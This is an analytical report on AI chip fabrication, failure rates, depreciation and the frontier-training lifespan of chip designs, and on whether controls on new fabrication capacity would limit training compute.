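# AI Chip Replacement Cycles and the Value of Controls on New Fabrication Capacity

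## Fabs, chips and training compute: the argument for controlling new capacity

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of the largest models move to newer designs every few years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Some people who want to slow AI, and some governments that want to hold back a rival, therefore reason that if old chips soon matter little, limiting the construction of new chip factories should limit AI. Whether it would, by how much and how soon, depends on a long chain of industrial steps.

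### From wafer to trained model

Nvidia designs its AI chips but does not manufacture them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google also designs its TPUs without manufacturing them, and most of them go into its own data centres.

The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, typically 300 mm across. Machines called tools build up the circuits in layers. One tool deposits a film of material and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography tool then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto the coating, and an etching tool removes the material left exposed after the coating is developed. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes an almost fully automated sequence of hundreds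 of steps in which small impurities can ruin a chip.

Each generation of the chipmaking process is called a node and is named in nanometres. The leading AI chips of 2025 were made at nodes between 5 nm and 3 nm. Outside China, making chips at these nodes requires lithography tools that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV tools), which only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes.

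Machines then cut the wafer into rectangular dies and test them. A logic die performs the calculations, but it would sit idle much of the time without very fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC joins logic and HBM on a thin layer of silicon wiring using a process it calls CoWoS, a form of advanced packaging.

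The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres, the largest of which take about two years to build. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of chips in parallel. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, OpenAI used an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips for GPT-3, released in 2020, and reportedly 25,000 of a newer design for GPT-4 in 2023. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI sees economic reasons for developers to limit runs to roughly nine months.

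Even when every factory already exists, a logic die made today contributes to a model finished about nine to fourteen months from now. TSMC makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chip then takes another 1.5 to 6 months to start running in a data centre. The total also includes a four-month training run.

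### Four quantities

People discussing chip limits often confuse four quantities. Fabrication capacity is the most that fabs, memory plants and packaging lines can make in a year with their installed tools. Chip production is the computing power of the AI chips they actually make in a year. The compute stock is the total computing power of all working AI chips at a given time. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model.

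Because chips differ so much in power, production and stock are usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

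An invented example with round numbers shows how the four come apart. Suppose that every AI chip is an H100 and that the world's factories could make 1.5 million a year if they made nothing else. They give a third of their lines to phone chips, so production is 1 million. The year opens with a stock of 1 million chips, of which a tenth fail or go out of service, and it closes with 1.9 million. One developer rents 100,000 chips for 10 million seconds, a little under four months. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak; suppose that a quarter of this turns into useful work. The training compute is then

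100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.25 × 10⁷ = 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is also Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI whose training run was the largest publicly known by mid-2026.

A rule forbidding any new tools would not immediately stop growth in AI chip production, the stock of chips or training compute. The factories could still raise production by half by converting their phone lines to AI chips. Even if they didn't, the stock would grow to 2.71 million by the end of the following year, because a million chips would enter service and only 190,000 would leave it. The developer could double its training compute by renting 200,000 chips or by training for nearly eight months.

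Actual figures for capacity, production and stock differ just as much. By the end of 2025, TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power, because the newer chips were more powerful. Chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, perhaps 16 million of these were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A training run on 100,000 H100s would use 0.6% of that running stock.

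### The argument and where it could fail

The case for capacity controls, meaning rules that limit the addition of fabs or tools, can now take the form of five premises:

1. A chip design stops being useful for training frontier models within a few years of its release.
2. Frontier training therefore depends on recent chip production.
3. Chip production depends on fabrication capacity.
4. Governments can limit the growth of capacity, because few firms supply it.
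5. A limit on new capacity therefore limits training compute, after a delay.

For chip designs released since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and the last frontier model trained on it, where a frontier model is one of the ten largest by training compute at the time of its publication. But much better chips kept arriving during this period. If they arrived more slowly, developers might well train on old chips for longer.

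Developers would depend on recent production even if chips never wore out or became obsolete, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would still make up a large majority of the stock. But a capacity control that ended this growth would make older chips a larger share of the stock available for training each year. This is awkward for the argument, because its first two premises describe a fast-growing industry and the policy is meant to stop that growth.

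Packaging and memory show most clearly that AI chip production depends on capacity. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased as TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity, which grew roughly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. Memory then became scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027 and mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including EUV tools. The argument is weaker for logic. The same four designers used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, so they could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers and raise production without a new logic fab. A freeze that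 covered memory and packaging would therefore probably limit production sooner than one on logic fabs alone.

The fourth premise depends on there being few suppliers: one maker of EUV tools, one dominant fab company and three makers of HBM. Few other industries of this size would be so easy to regulate from a handful of places. But the premise fails if a large country outside the agreement builds its own supply chain, and China has begun to do so. Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

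The last premise follows from the other four only with a further assumption, that developers cannot make up for scarce new chips by taking a larger share of the existing stock or by using their share differently. At present they can. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers that start with a fifth of the stock and expand a third faster than the world as a whole hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, their growth has to follow the world's.

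A company short of chips could also cut its experiments to protect its largest training run. According to media reports summarised by Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Cutting experiments might slow a company's research a good deal without reducing training compute, the quantity in the fifth premise.

Some leading models need less compute than outsiders had supposed. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the assumptions of the example above, 100,000 H100s can perform that many operations in 23 days. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) considered the news very bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. It is also bad for capacity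 controls, though in a narrower way, because the existing stock of chips can supply frontier training runs for longer if those runs are smaller.

### Capacity controls and other limits

How soon a limit on AI hardware takes effect depends on which of the four quantities it acts on. A capacity control acts on the production ceiling, so it has no effect until production reaches that ceiling. Export controls on chipmaking tools are capacity controls aimed at China. The United States and several allies restrict sales of EUV tools and other equipment to the country, and equipment was among the first targets of the American rules. Worldwide capacity limits, meant to slow AI everywhere, exist only as proposals.

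A cap on production, unlike a freeze on new tools, would require factories to make fewer AI chips than their tools allow. In the invented world above, a cap of 500,000 chips a year would halve production within months, while a freeze would still let factories raise it by half.

Limits on sales affect who gets chips but don't necessarily change how many exist. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has since tightened the rules several times and partially loosened them once. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of the country's compute. EUV tools are harder to smuggle than chips, which are small and number in the millions, because a tool can weigh 165 tons and only one company makes them. This is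 one reason to prefer controls on tools, at least when the aim is to keep capacity out of a particular country.

Limits on use apply to training compute directly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, for an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and a requirement to declare runs above 10²². The 100,000 H100s in the example would exceed the 10²⁴ limit in under six hours. Such a limit could restrict training from the day it came into force, but inspectors would have to know what people were doing with chips they already owned. With a control on new fabrication capacity, inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch, and chips already in data centres would keep working as before.

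Another kind of limit does not involve hardware. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company commit not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that the measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Unlike controls on factories, a limit of this kind would hold however few operations a model took to train.

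## Physical failure and economic value of ageing AI chips

The effect of a control on new fabrication capacity depends partly on how long existing chips last. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks and nobody repairs it. Its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run, which can happen while it still works. Either event adds to the retirement rate, the share of the compute stock that fails or goes out of use each year.

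Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes concerns a different figure, the accounting life, which is the number of years over which a company spreads the price of its equipment as depreciation. If a company pays $30,000 for a chip and chooses six years, it records a cost of $5,000 a year. If it chooses three, it records $10,000 a year for three years and nothing afterwards. Managers set the period in advance, usually for many kinds of server together. It is therefore at best a forecast of the average server's economic life, and a particular chip may fail in its second year or still earn money in its ninth.

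### How often chips fail

Estimates of the annual failure rate of data-centre GPUs range from well under 1% to about 30%, and much of the difference comes from what people counted.

The high figure comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation. It assumes that compute depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year, which would remove 26% of the stock in one year and 78% in five. *GATE* bases this rate on a 2020 study of Titan by George Ostrouchov and colleagues. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. According to *GATE*, these GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, although replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years.

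Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, traces the failures that began in 2016 to a resistor that corroded on the GPUs' circuit boards. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, also places the manufacturing fault on the card and "not on the GPU chip itself". In Titan's early years, a GPU failure stopped a job about once a week, compared with the one a day that the operators had projected. This was about 52 failures a year, or 0.3% of the machine's GPUs. Failures peaked at 12 a day, an annual rate of 23%, when Titan had been in service for three and a half years. By July 2017 the operators had replaced about 9,500 cards. Zimmer and colleagues put failures at roughly one a day among the new cards, or 4% a year, and five a day among the remaining old cards, or 20%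 a year.

Most of the early cards never had a recorded failure. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,220 failures (22%) among 19,319 units that entered service before 2016. This is hard to reconcile with a mean life of 2.8 years across all units. If each had served for only 2.8 years, 4,220 failures would come to 8% a year, and thousands of units served much longer, which makes the rate lower still. The count misses some failures that would have occurred, because the operators removed the cards most likely to fail before they failed. But a rate of 0.3 still looks far too high for Titan as a whole, let alone for machines without the faulty resistor. Using a single rate also assumes that a chip is equally likely to fail at any age, whereas many of Titan's failures clustered around three and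 a half years, as one would expect of a part that slowly corrodes.

Heat also shortened the life of Titan's GPUs. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, and cards near the top failed sooner. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, estimated from the study's survival curves that over 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled third of the machine were still working after three years. After six years the figure was above 90% in the coolest positions and above 60% in the warmest. Oak Ridge then shut Titan down in favour of a newer machine, so many of the surviving cards reached the end of their economic life before they failed.

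The other widely quoted failure rate, 9% a year, comes from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 419 unexpected interruptions hit the training run during a period of 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, scaled these up to a year. With 16,384 GPUs in the cluster, the sum is

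(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1% a year.

Meta lists the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but 30.1% of 419 is 126, which would lower the annual rate to 8.2%. The percentage is probably the misprint, because the listed causes add up to 419 only with 148.

A larger problem is that an interruption does not always mean a chip has permanently failed. The GPUs in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can force the whole job to restart, but that GPU may work again after a reset or a repair. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, and automated systems handled everything else. A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) traces 37 interruptions in a later Meta job to seven servers. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research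 Clusters* (2024) reports that a search of two Meta research clusters found 40 such machines, and the failure rate of large jobs fell from 14% to 4%.

The later job, which used about 32,000 GPUs, also had a lower rate of GPU faults. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, 32% of them caused by GPUs or their memory. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 3.3% per GPU per year. Some faults in the connections between devices also involved GPUs, and counting all of them would raise the figure to about 5%. Meta credits part of the improvement to fixing particular faults and quickly isolating faulty GPUs. So the 9% is better read as a rough upper limit on the rate at which training Llama 3 destroyed chips than as an estimate of that rate.

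*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) includes a similar upper-limit calculation, in which the hardware would have an expected life of 3.7 years if every observed failure had been fatal. The study leaves failures out of its cost model because Nvidia's warranty covers defects and because better chips reduce the value of old ones much faster than breakdowns do. That is reasonable for estimating what a training run costs its developer, but less reasonable under a capacity control, since a warranty replacement still has to come from somebody's production. Oak Ridge had this supply problem when it wanted to replace all of Titan's cards. Nvidia had stopped making the model, and the laboratory could get enough for only about half the machine.

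### How long chips stay in service

How long operators use their chips is a useful check on these rates, and it points to long lives. For example, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years, busy 85–94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more. The study spreads the emissions from manufacturing the GPUs over ten years.

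Commercial clouds have kept GPUs for about as long. Microsoft's Azure withdrew its servers with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after Nvidia released those designs. The individual cards were probably somewhat younger, since Azure installed them after the release. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, as Goedecke notes. In February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020, and that these servers were completely sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Garman has a commercial interest in stressing the servers' durability, since AWS sells the use of them. Such statements also don't establish a failure rate, because a cloud company can keep an old service open by repairing some machines with parts from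 others or by drawing on a stock of unused chips. But they show that a data centre can get many years of heavy use out of a GPU.

The claim that AI chips last only one to three years has a much weaker basis. Shilov reported it in 2024 from a social-media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, who was quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The architect estimated that GPUs under the usual load in a cloud data centre would last one or two years, and three at most. Shilov found this plausible, given how much heat the chips produce, but warned that he could not verify the architect's identity. Goedecke suspects that the quote came from an interview arranged by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, which rewards them for sounding confident.

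A year later, Kshirsagar stated the claim more firmly in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for a technology policy centre at Princeton University. He wrote that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years, but the evidence of physical wear he described was the same architect's remark. Shilov's article does not support the claim well either. Shilov calculated that at a failure rate of 9% a year, about 27% of GPUs would fail within three years, which would leave nearly three quarters still working at the age by which the architect expected all of them to have failed.

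### Accounting lives and the Burry dispute

Until 2025 the large cloud companies were mostly lengthening the accounting lives of their servers. Microsoft went from four years to six in July 2022, and Alphabet did the same in January 2023. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon, which had similar hardware, shortened the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. In its annual report, Amazon attributed the shorter life to the faster pace of technical change, particularly in AI.

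Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, criticized the longer depreciation schedules in November 2025. He estimated that the big cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that because Nvidia releases new products every two to three years, buyers of its chips should not assume longer useful lives than before. Burry had a financial interest in the argument, since his fund had disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

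Kshirsagar had made a similar case the month before, using Microsoft as an example. Suppose the company spends $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. Depreciating one year's hardware purchases over three years costs about $13 billion annually, while depreciating them over six costs less than $7 billion. The longer schedule makes the business look more profitable while it is winning customers. This effect fades if spending levels off, because a company that buys $40 billion of hardware every year will eventually record $40 billion of annual depreciation, after three years on the shorter schedule or six on the longer one. Kshirsagar accepts that the accounts eventually catch up, but he expects large companies to have locked in their customers by then.

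All this matters to shareholders and competitors but much less to the compute stock, because a chip does not stop working when its book value reaches zero. Burry's reasoning also overlooks supply. A new product every two years makes the old one less valuable, but how much less depends on whether buyers can get enough of the new one.

An Nvidia spokesperson replied by pointing to the second-hand market, where chips that once trained leading models are used for inference (running finished models for users) and later for general scientific computing. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, since customers will pay more for a chip they expect to use or resell for years.

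Kshirsagar answered in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He wrote that Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and that there were far too few buyers of used chips to absorb that volume later at good prices. Most businesses rent their computing from the same large clouds that would be selling the old chips. He also pointed to Tesla, whose used cars lost 25–30% of their value in a year after it cut the price of new ones, because few people would buy a used car for the price of a new one. Better chips at a similar price should have the same effect on old chips. If he is right, the rental prices of old chips should fall too.

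### What an H100 earns

In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel put the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. This covers the chip and its server, networking, the data centre, staff, spare parts and the cost of credit. Over five years (43,800 hours), the owner has to bring in about $61,000 per chip to break even. At $2.00 an hour, a typical rent in 2024, revenue would be about $88,000 per chip.

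Patel then described what would happen if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips. About every two years, Nvidia offers three to four times the performance for 1.5 to 2 times the price. An H100 worth $2.00 an hour in 2024 would therefore be worth $1.00 in 2026, when its successor, Blackwell, is plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027, when the next generation, Rubin, is plentiful too. He gave no figures for 2025 or 2028. If we assume $1.50 and $0.50, the chip brings in about $50,000 over five years and its owner loses $11,000.

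On this path an H100 would be losing money by its fourth year, as some pessimists expect, in the sense that its rent of $0.70 an hour would be half its full hourly cost. But the owner has already spent most of that cost and cannot recover it by switching the chip off, so the chip is worth running as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. Shilov puts the power consumption of a modern data-centre GPU at 700 watts or more. If cooling and the rest of the server double this, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, power costs 11 cents an hour. Even if staff, repairs and space brought the total to 35 cents, the owner would do better to keep renting the chip out, so a chip that was a poor investment could still have a long economic life.

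Rents in 2026 did not follow this path. Patel had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. An owner who earned $2.00 an hour for two years and then $2.40 for three would take in about $98,000, which is 60% more than the full cost. Patel argues that because new chips are scarce, the rent depends on what a customer can earn with an H100 and not on what a newer chip would cost. He also says that an H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in 2026, than it could with the much weaker GPT-4, and that customers will pay far more for that text.

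He even said that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier. This would be wrong as a statement about rents. According to Kshirsagar's post for Princeton CITP, H100s once rented for over $8 an hour, and Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indices, put the rate at $2.10 on 17 December 2025. The $2.40 is also the top of a range, and it comes from an analyst whose firm sells research to the chip industry and who chose not to identify the customers. Such prices apply to a limited part of the market. Patel said that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has more than 98% of its computing power on contracts longer than three years and cannot raise those rents when the market goes up.

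Kshirsagar read the December prices as a collapse, with rents down to running costs plus a small margin. But the H100's rent of $2.10 was 50% above the $1.40 cost that Patel calculated, which includes the purchase of the chip. Both can be right about costs only if many owners paid far more for their H100s, or financed them on much worse terms, than Patel assumed. The price of the older A100 is even harder to reconcile with a collapse. It rented for $1.35, or 64% of the H100's rent, with about a third of the peak speed. Customers were therefore paying about twice as much per unit of computing power for a design more than five years old. Some of them may have had small jobs that didn't need the faster chip, but the price still suggests that the A100 wasn't obsolete.

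### From training to inference

The move from training to inference that Nvidia describes has a technical cause as well as a commercial one, because unreliable chips disrupt large training runs the most. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job using 4,000 of Titan's old GPUs would have a failure every 11 hours, compared with every 57 hours on new ones, so they changed the scheduling to give large jobs the newer GPUs and small jobs the older ones.

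Failures interrupt larger training runs more often. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole run took up to 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for useful training. They raised this to 80% with software that restarts only the group of GPUs containing the fault while the others continue. Inference at this scale does not need such software, because a faulty server interrupts only the requests it is handling. Ageing chips can therefore cause problems in frontier training years before they stop being useful elsewhere, though better software can delay those problems.

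Limited electricity can end a chip's economic life sooner than calculations based on rental prices suggest. According to figures Goedecke cites, Nvidia's newer B100 draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. A data centre that cannot get more power could do two and a half times as much work by replacing its A100s, and might scrap them while they were still profitable. Kshirsagar thinks the same pressure will make H100s uneconomic at any price, and cites an index that rates Blackwell chips as about 25 times as efficient. Two months earlier, he had put Blackwell's inference speed at four to five times the H100's. Efficiency and speed are different measures, but he does not give enough support for the 25-fold figure.

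The owner can make this swap only if new chips are available. Kshirsagar's case against the second-hand market also depends on large numbers of better chips arriving every 12 to 18 months. An effective capacity control would stop that, giving owners good reason to keep old chips running longer.

Those chips would still affect training compute even if nobody trained a frontier model on them again. A company that serves its customers with A100s needs fewer new chips for inference and can use more of its new chips for training. Judging by peak speed, every three A100s kept in service would free roughly one H100.

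## How long a chip design is used for frontier training

AI chips usually stop being used to train frontier models well before they stop working. Microsoft's cloud kept some Nvidia designs in service for seven to nine years after their release, while Epoch AI found that a modern design is last used to train a frontier model at a median age of 3.9 years. The case for capacity controls relies on the 3.9-year figure, so it depends on how Epoch AI calculated that figure and whether it would hold if new chips stopped arriving.

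### Epoch AI's measurement

The frontier lifespan of a chip design runs from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model (one of the ten largest at the time) trained on it. Epoch AI combined databases of AI models and chips and excluded consumer graphics cards, which left 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

The lifespan of a design that developers are still using can't be measured yet, so the study excluded every design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months. The cutoff was seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same modern design had been shorter. Twelve designs remained, five of them from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onward. Their lifespans, in years, were as follows.

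| Models counted | Chip designs | Number of designs | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | V100 and later | 5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Frontier | Before the V100 | 7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| All notable | V100 and later | 9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.5 |

The last row covers a wider set of notable models, many of them smaller, with a cut-off of six months. This wider set has a lower median because it includes unpopular designs that trained a few models and then disappeared. The longest lifespan, 6.5 years, is a better guide to how long developers can keep training models of some kind on a popular design.

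The number of models per design probably also explains part of the difference between the first two rows. Designs from before the V100 were each used to train an average of 2.1 frontier models, compared with 9.3 for later designs. The last of nine models tends to come later than the last of two, even if the chips go out of date equally fast. The rise from 2.6 to 3.9 years is therefore weak evidence that chips now stay at the frontier for longer.

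### What the 3.9 years leaves out

The lifespan starts when Nvidia or Google releases the design, but many buyers get their chips much later. A developer that installs a chip two years after release has a median of 1.9 years of frontier training left. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chip did not account for more than half of the total performance in its dataset until July 2024.

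Even early buyers may have to wait to use a new design for their largest training runs. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025), Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. Its software was immature and the copper links between its chips were unreliable.

The end date is also somewhat late, because developers publish a model weeks or months after finishing training. If training takes four months and the developer publishes the model two months later, a model published when its chip design is 3.9 years old began training when the design was 3.4 years old.

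Excluding designs still in use lowers the median, because a recent design that fails to catch on enters the sample quickly, while one that developers keep using stays out until they stop. But the rule evidently removed only two of the 14 designs, and even if both outlast all five modern designs in the sample, the median of the seven cannot exceed 4.5 years.

Five designs are a very small sample. If they were independent draws from one distribution, all five would have a 6% chance (2 × ½⁵) of falling on the same side of the true median, so a 94% confidence interval for the median would cover the whole range, from 2.3 to 4.5 years. But the designs are not independent, because the same few companies chose among them. Epoch AI reports that it could identify the chips behind only 64 of 88 frontier models, and that nine of the remaining 24 could affect the results. It does not explain why this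 count is 88 when the main one is 149.

### The chips behind recent models

OpenAI used V100s for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly A100s for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. Each design was about three years old at the time.

The H100 seems to have been used for frontier training for a similar length of time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said that H100, H200 and GB200 chips supported its large-scale training, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, a hardware news site. The H100 was then a little over three years old. However, OpenAI was describing its infrastructure and did not say how much of the training used H100s.

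OpenAI's later disclosures mention only Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. According to SolaScript's *Inside NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72* (2026), Nvidia said that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, with GB200 systems. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that the run for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* describes them as 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, since that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs.

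If no developer has trained a frontier model on H100s since GPT-5.2, Epoch AI's rule would now put the H100's lifespan at just over three years, below the median. But most developers disclose too little to show whether any has. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Google trains Gemini on TPUs and that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, but it doesn't establish which chip generations trained their latest models.

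Academic researchers change chips more slowly. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counted 15,327 mentions of the A100 in research papers, 9,823 of the H100 and H200, and 902 of Blackwell chips. Mentions of the A100 were about as numerous as a year earlier, while mentions of the V100 fell by 34%.

### Why a working chip drops out

Much of the reason a chip design stops being used for frontier training is that training runs keep growing. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which compounds to a factor of about 530 over 3.9 years. A cluster that trained one of the ten largest models when its chips were new would fall out of the top ten even if newer chips were no faster, because rivals would be using more chips for longer.

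Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that about 27% of the growth in training compute comes from better chips, 40% from more chips and 33% from longer training runs. Without better chips, fivefold growth would fall to roughly 3.2-fold (5 to the power of 0.73). How long a chip design is used for frontier training therefore depends heavily on how fast developers add chips. Controls on new fabrication capacity would slow those additions, so an H100 could stay at the frontier well beyond the historical median.

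Developers still have good reasons to replace old chips with better ones, including electricity use. According to Patel and Nishball, the H100 draws 700 watts and the GB200 draws 1,200. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* lists 8-bit performance of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 and 5,000 trillion for the GB200. The newer chip therefore does 2.5 times the work for 1.7 times the power. Nvidia reports a larger gain in an industry benchmark, in which GB200 systems trained the largest model tested three times as fast as systems from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

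A site also has to power servers, networks and cooling. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, puts the total at 1.87 kilowatts per GB200. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100s and H200s, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per Hopper chip. A site limited to 100 megawatts could then run about 67,000 H100s or 53,000 GB200s, and the GB200s would train about 2.4 times as fast. But the largest operators have been getting more electricity. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, while their efficiency improved by only 1.34 times a year.

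Memory and links matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. Developers split it across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a GB200 has 186, so a model must be split into more pieces on H100s. Fast links connect eight H100s in a server but 72 GB200s in a rack. According to Patel, data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, around one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks.

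In ordinary training, the older chip's disadvantage beyond its lower peak speed seems modest. The GB200's threefold advantage in the benchmark was only a fifth larger than its 2.5-fold advantage in peak speed, and that extra fifth includes the combined effects of memory, links and software.

New number formats could widen the gap between newer and older chips. A chip can do more operations per second if each number takes up fewer bits. Nvidia designed the A100 mainly for 16-bit numbers and the H100 for 8-bit ones. The GB200 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the H100 is no faster. If developers learned to do most of their training in 4 bits, the GB200's advantage over the H100 in peak speed would grow from 2.5-fold to fivefold.

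However, smaller number formats raise actual training speed by less than they raise peak speed. In a test on 128 H100s, Patel and Nishball reached 54% of peak speed at 16 bits but only 39.5% of the higher peak at 8 bits, so halving the bits made training about 46% faster, not twice as fast. They also found that software updates during 2024 had made 16-bit training on the same chips 57% faster. Software updates can therefore speed up an ageing chip for a time, though it still falls behind newer ones.

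### Mixing generations in one run

A company that cannot replace all its old chips may not be able to speed up frontier training by adding them to a cluster of new ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) explains that frontier training has traditionally required identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation. If a cluster has equal numbers of H100s and GB200s, each chip gets the same amount of work, and the GB200s are three times as fast, the GB200s spend two thirds of their time waiting for the H100s. The mixed cluster then trains more slowly than the GB200s would alone.

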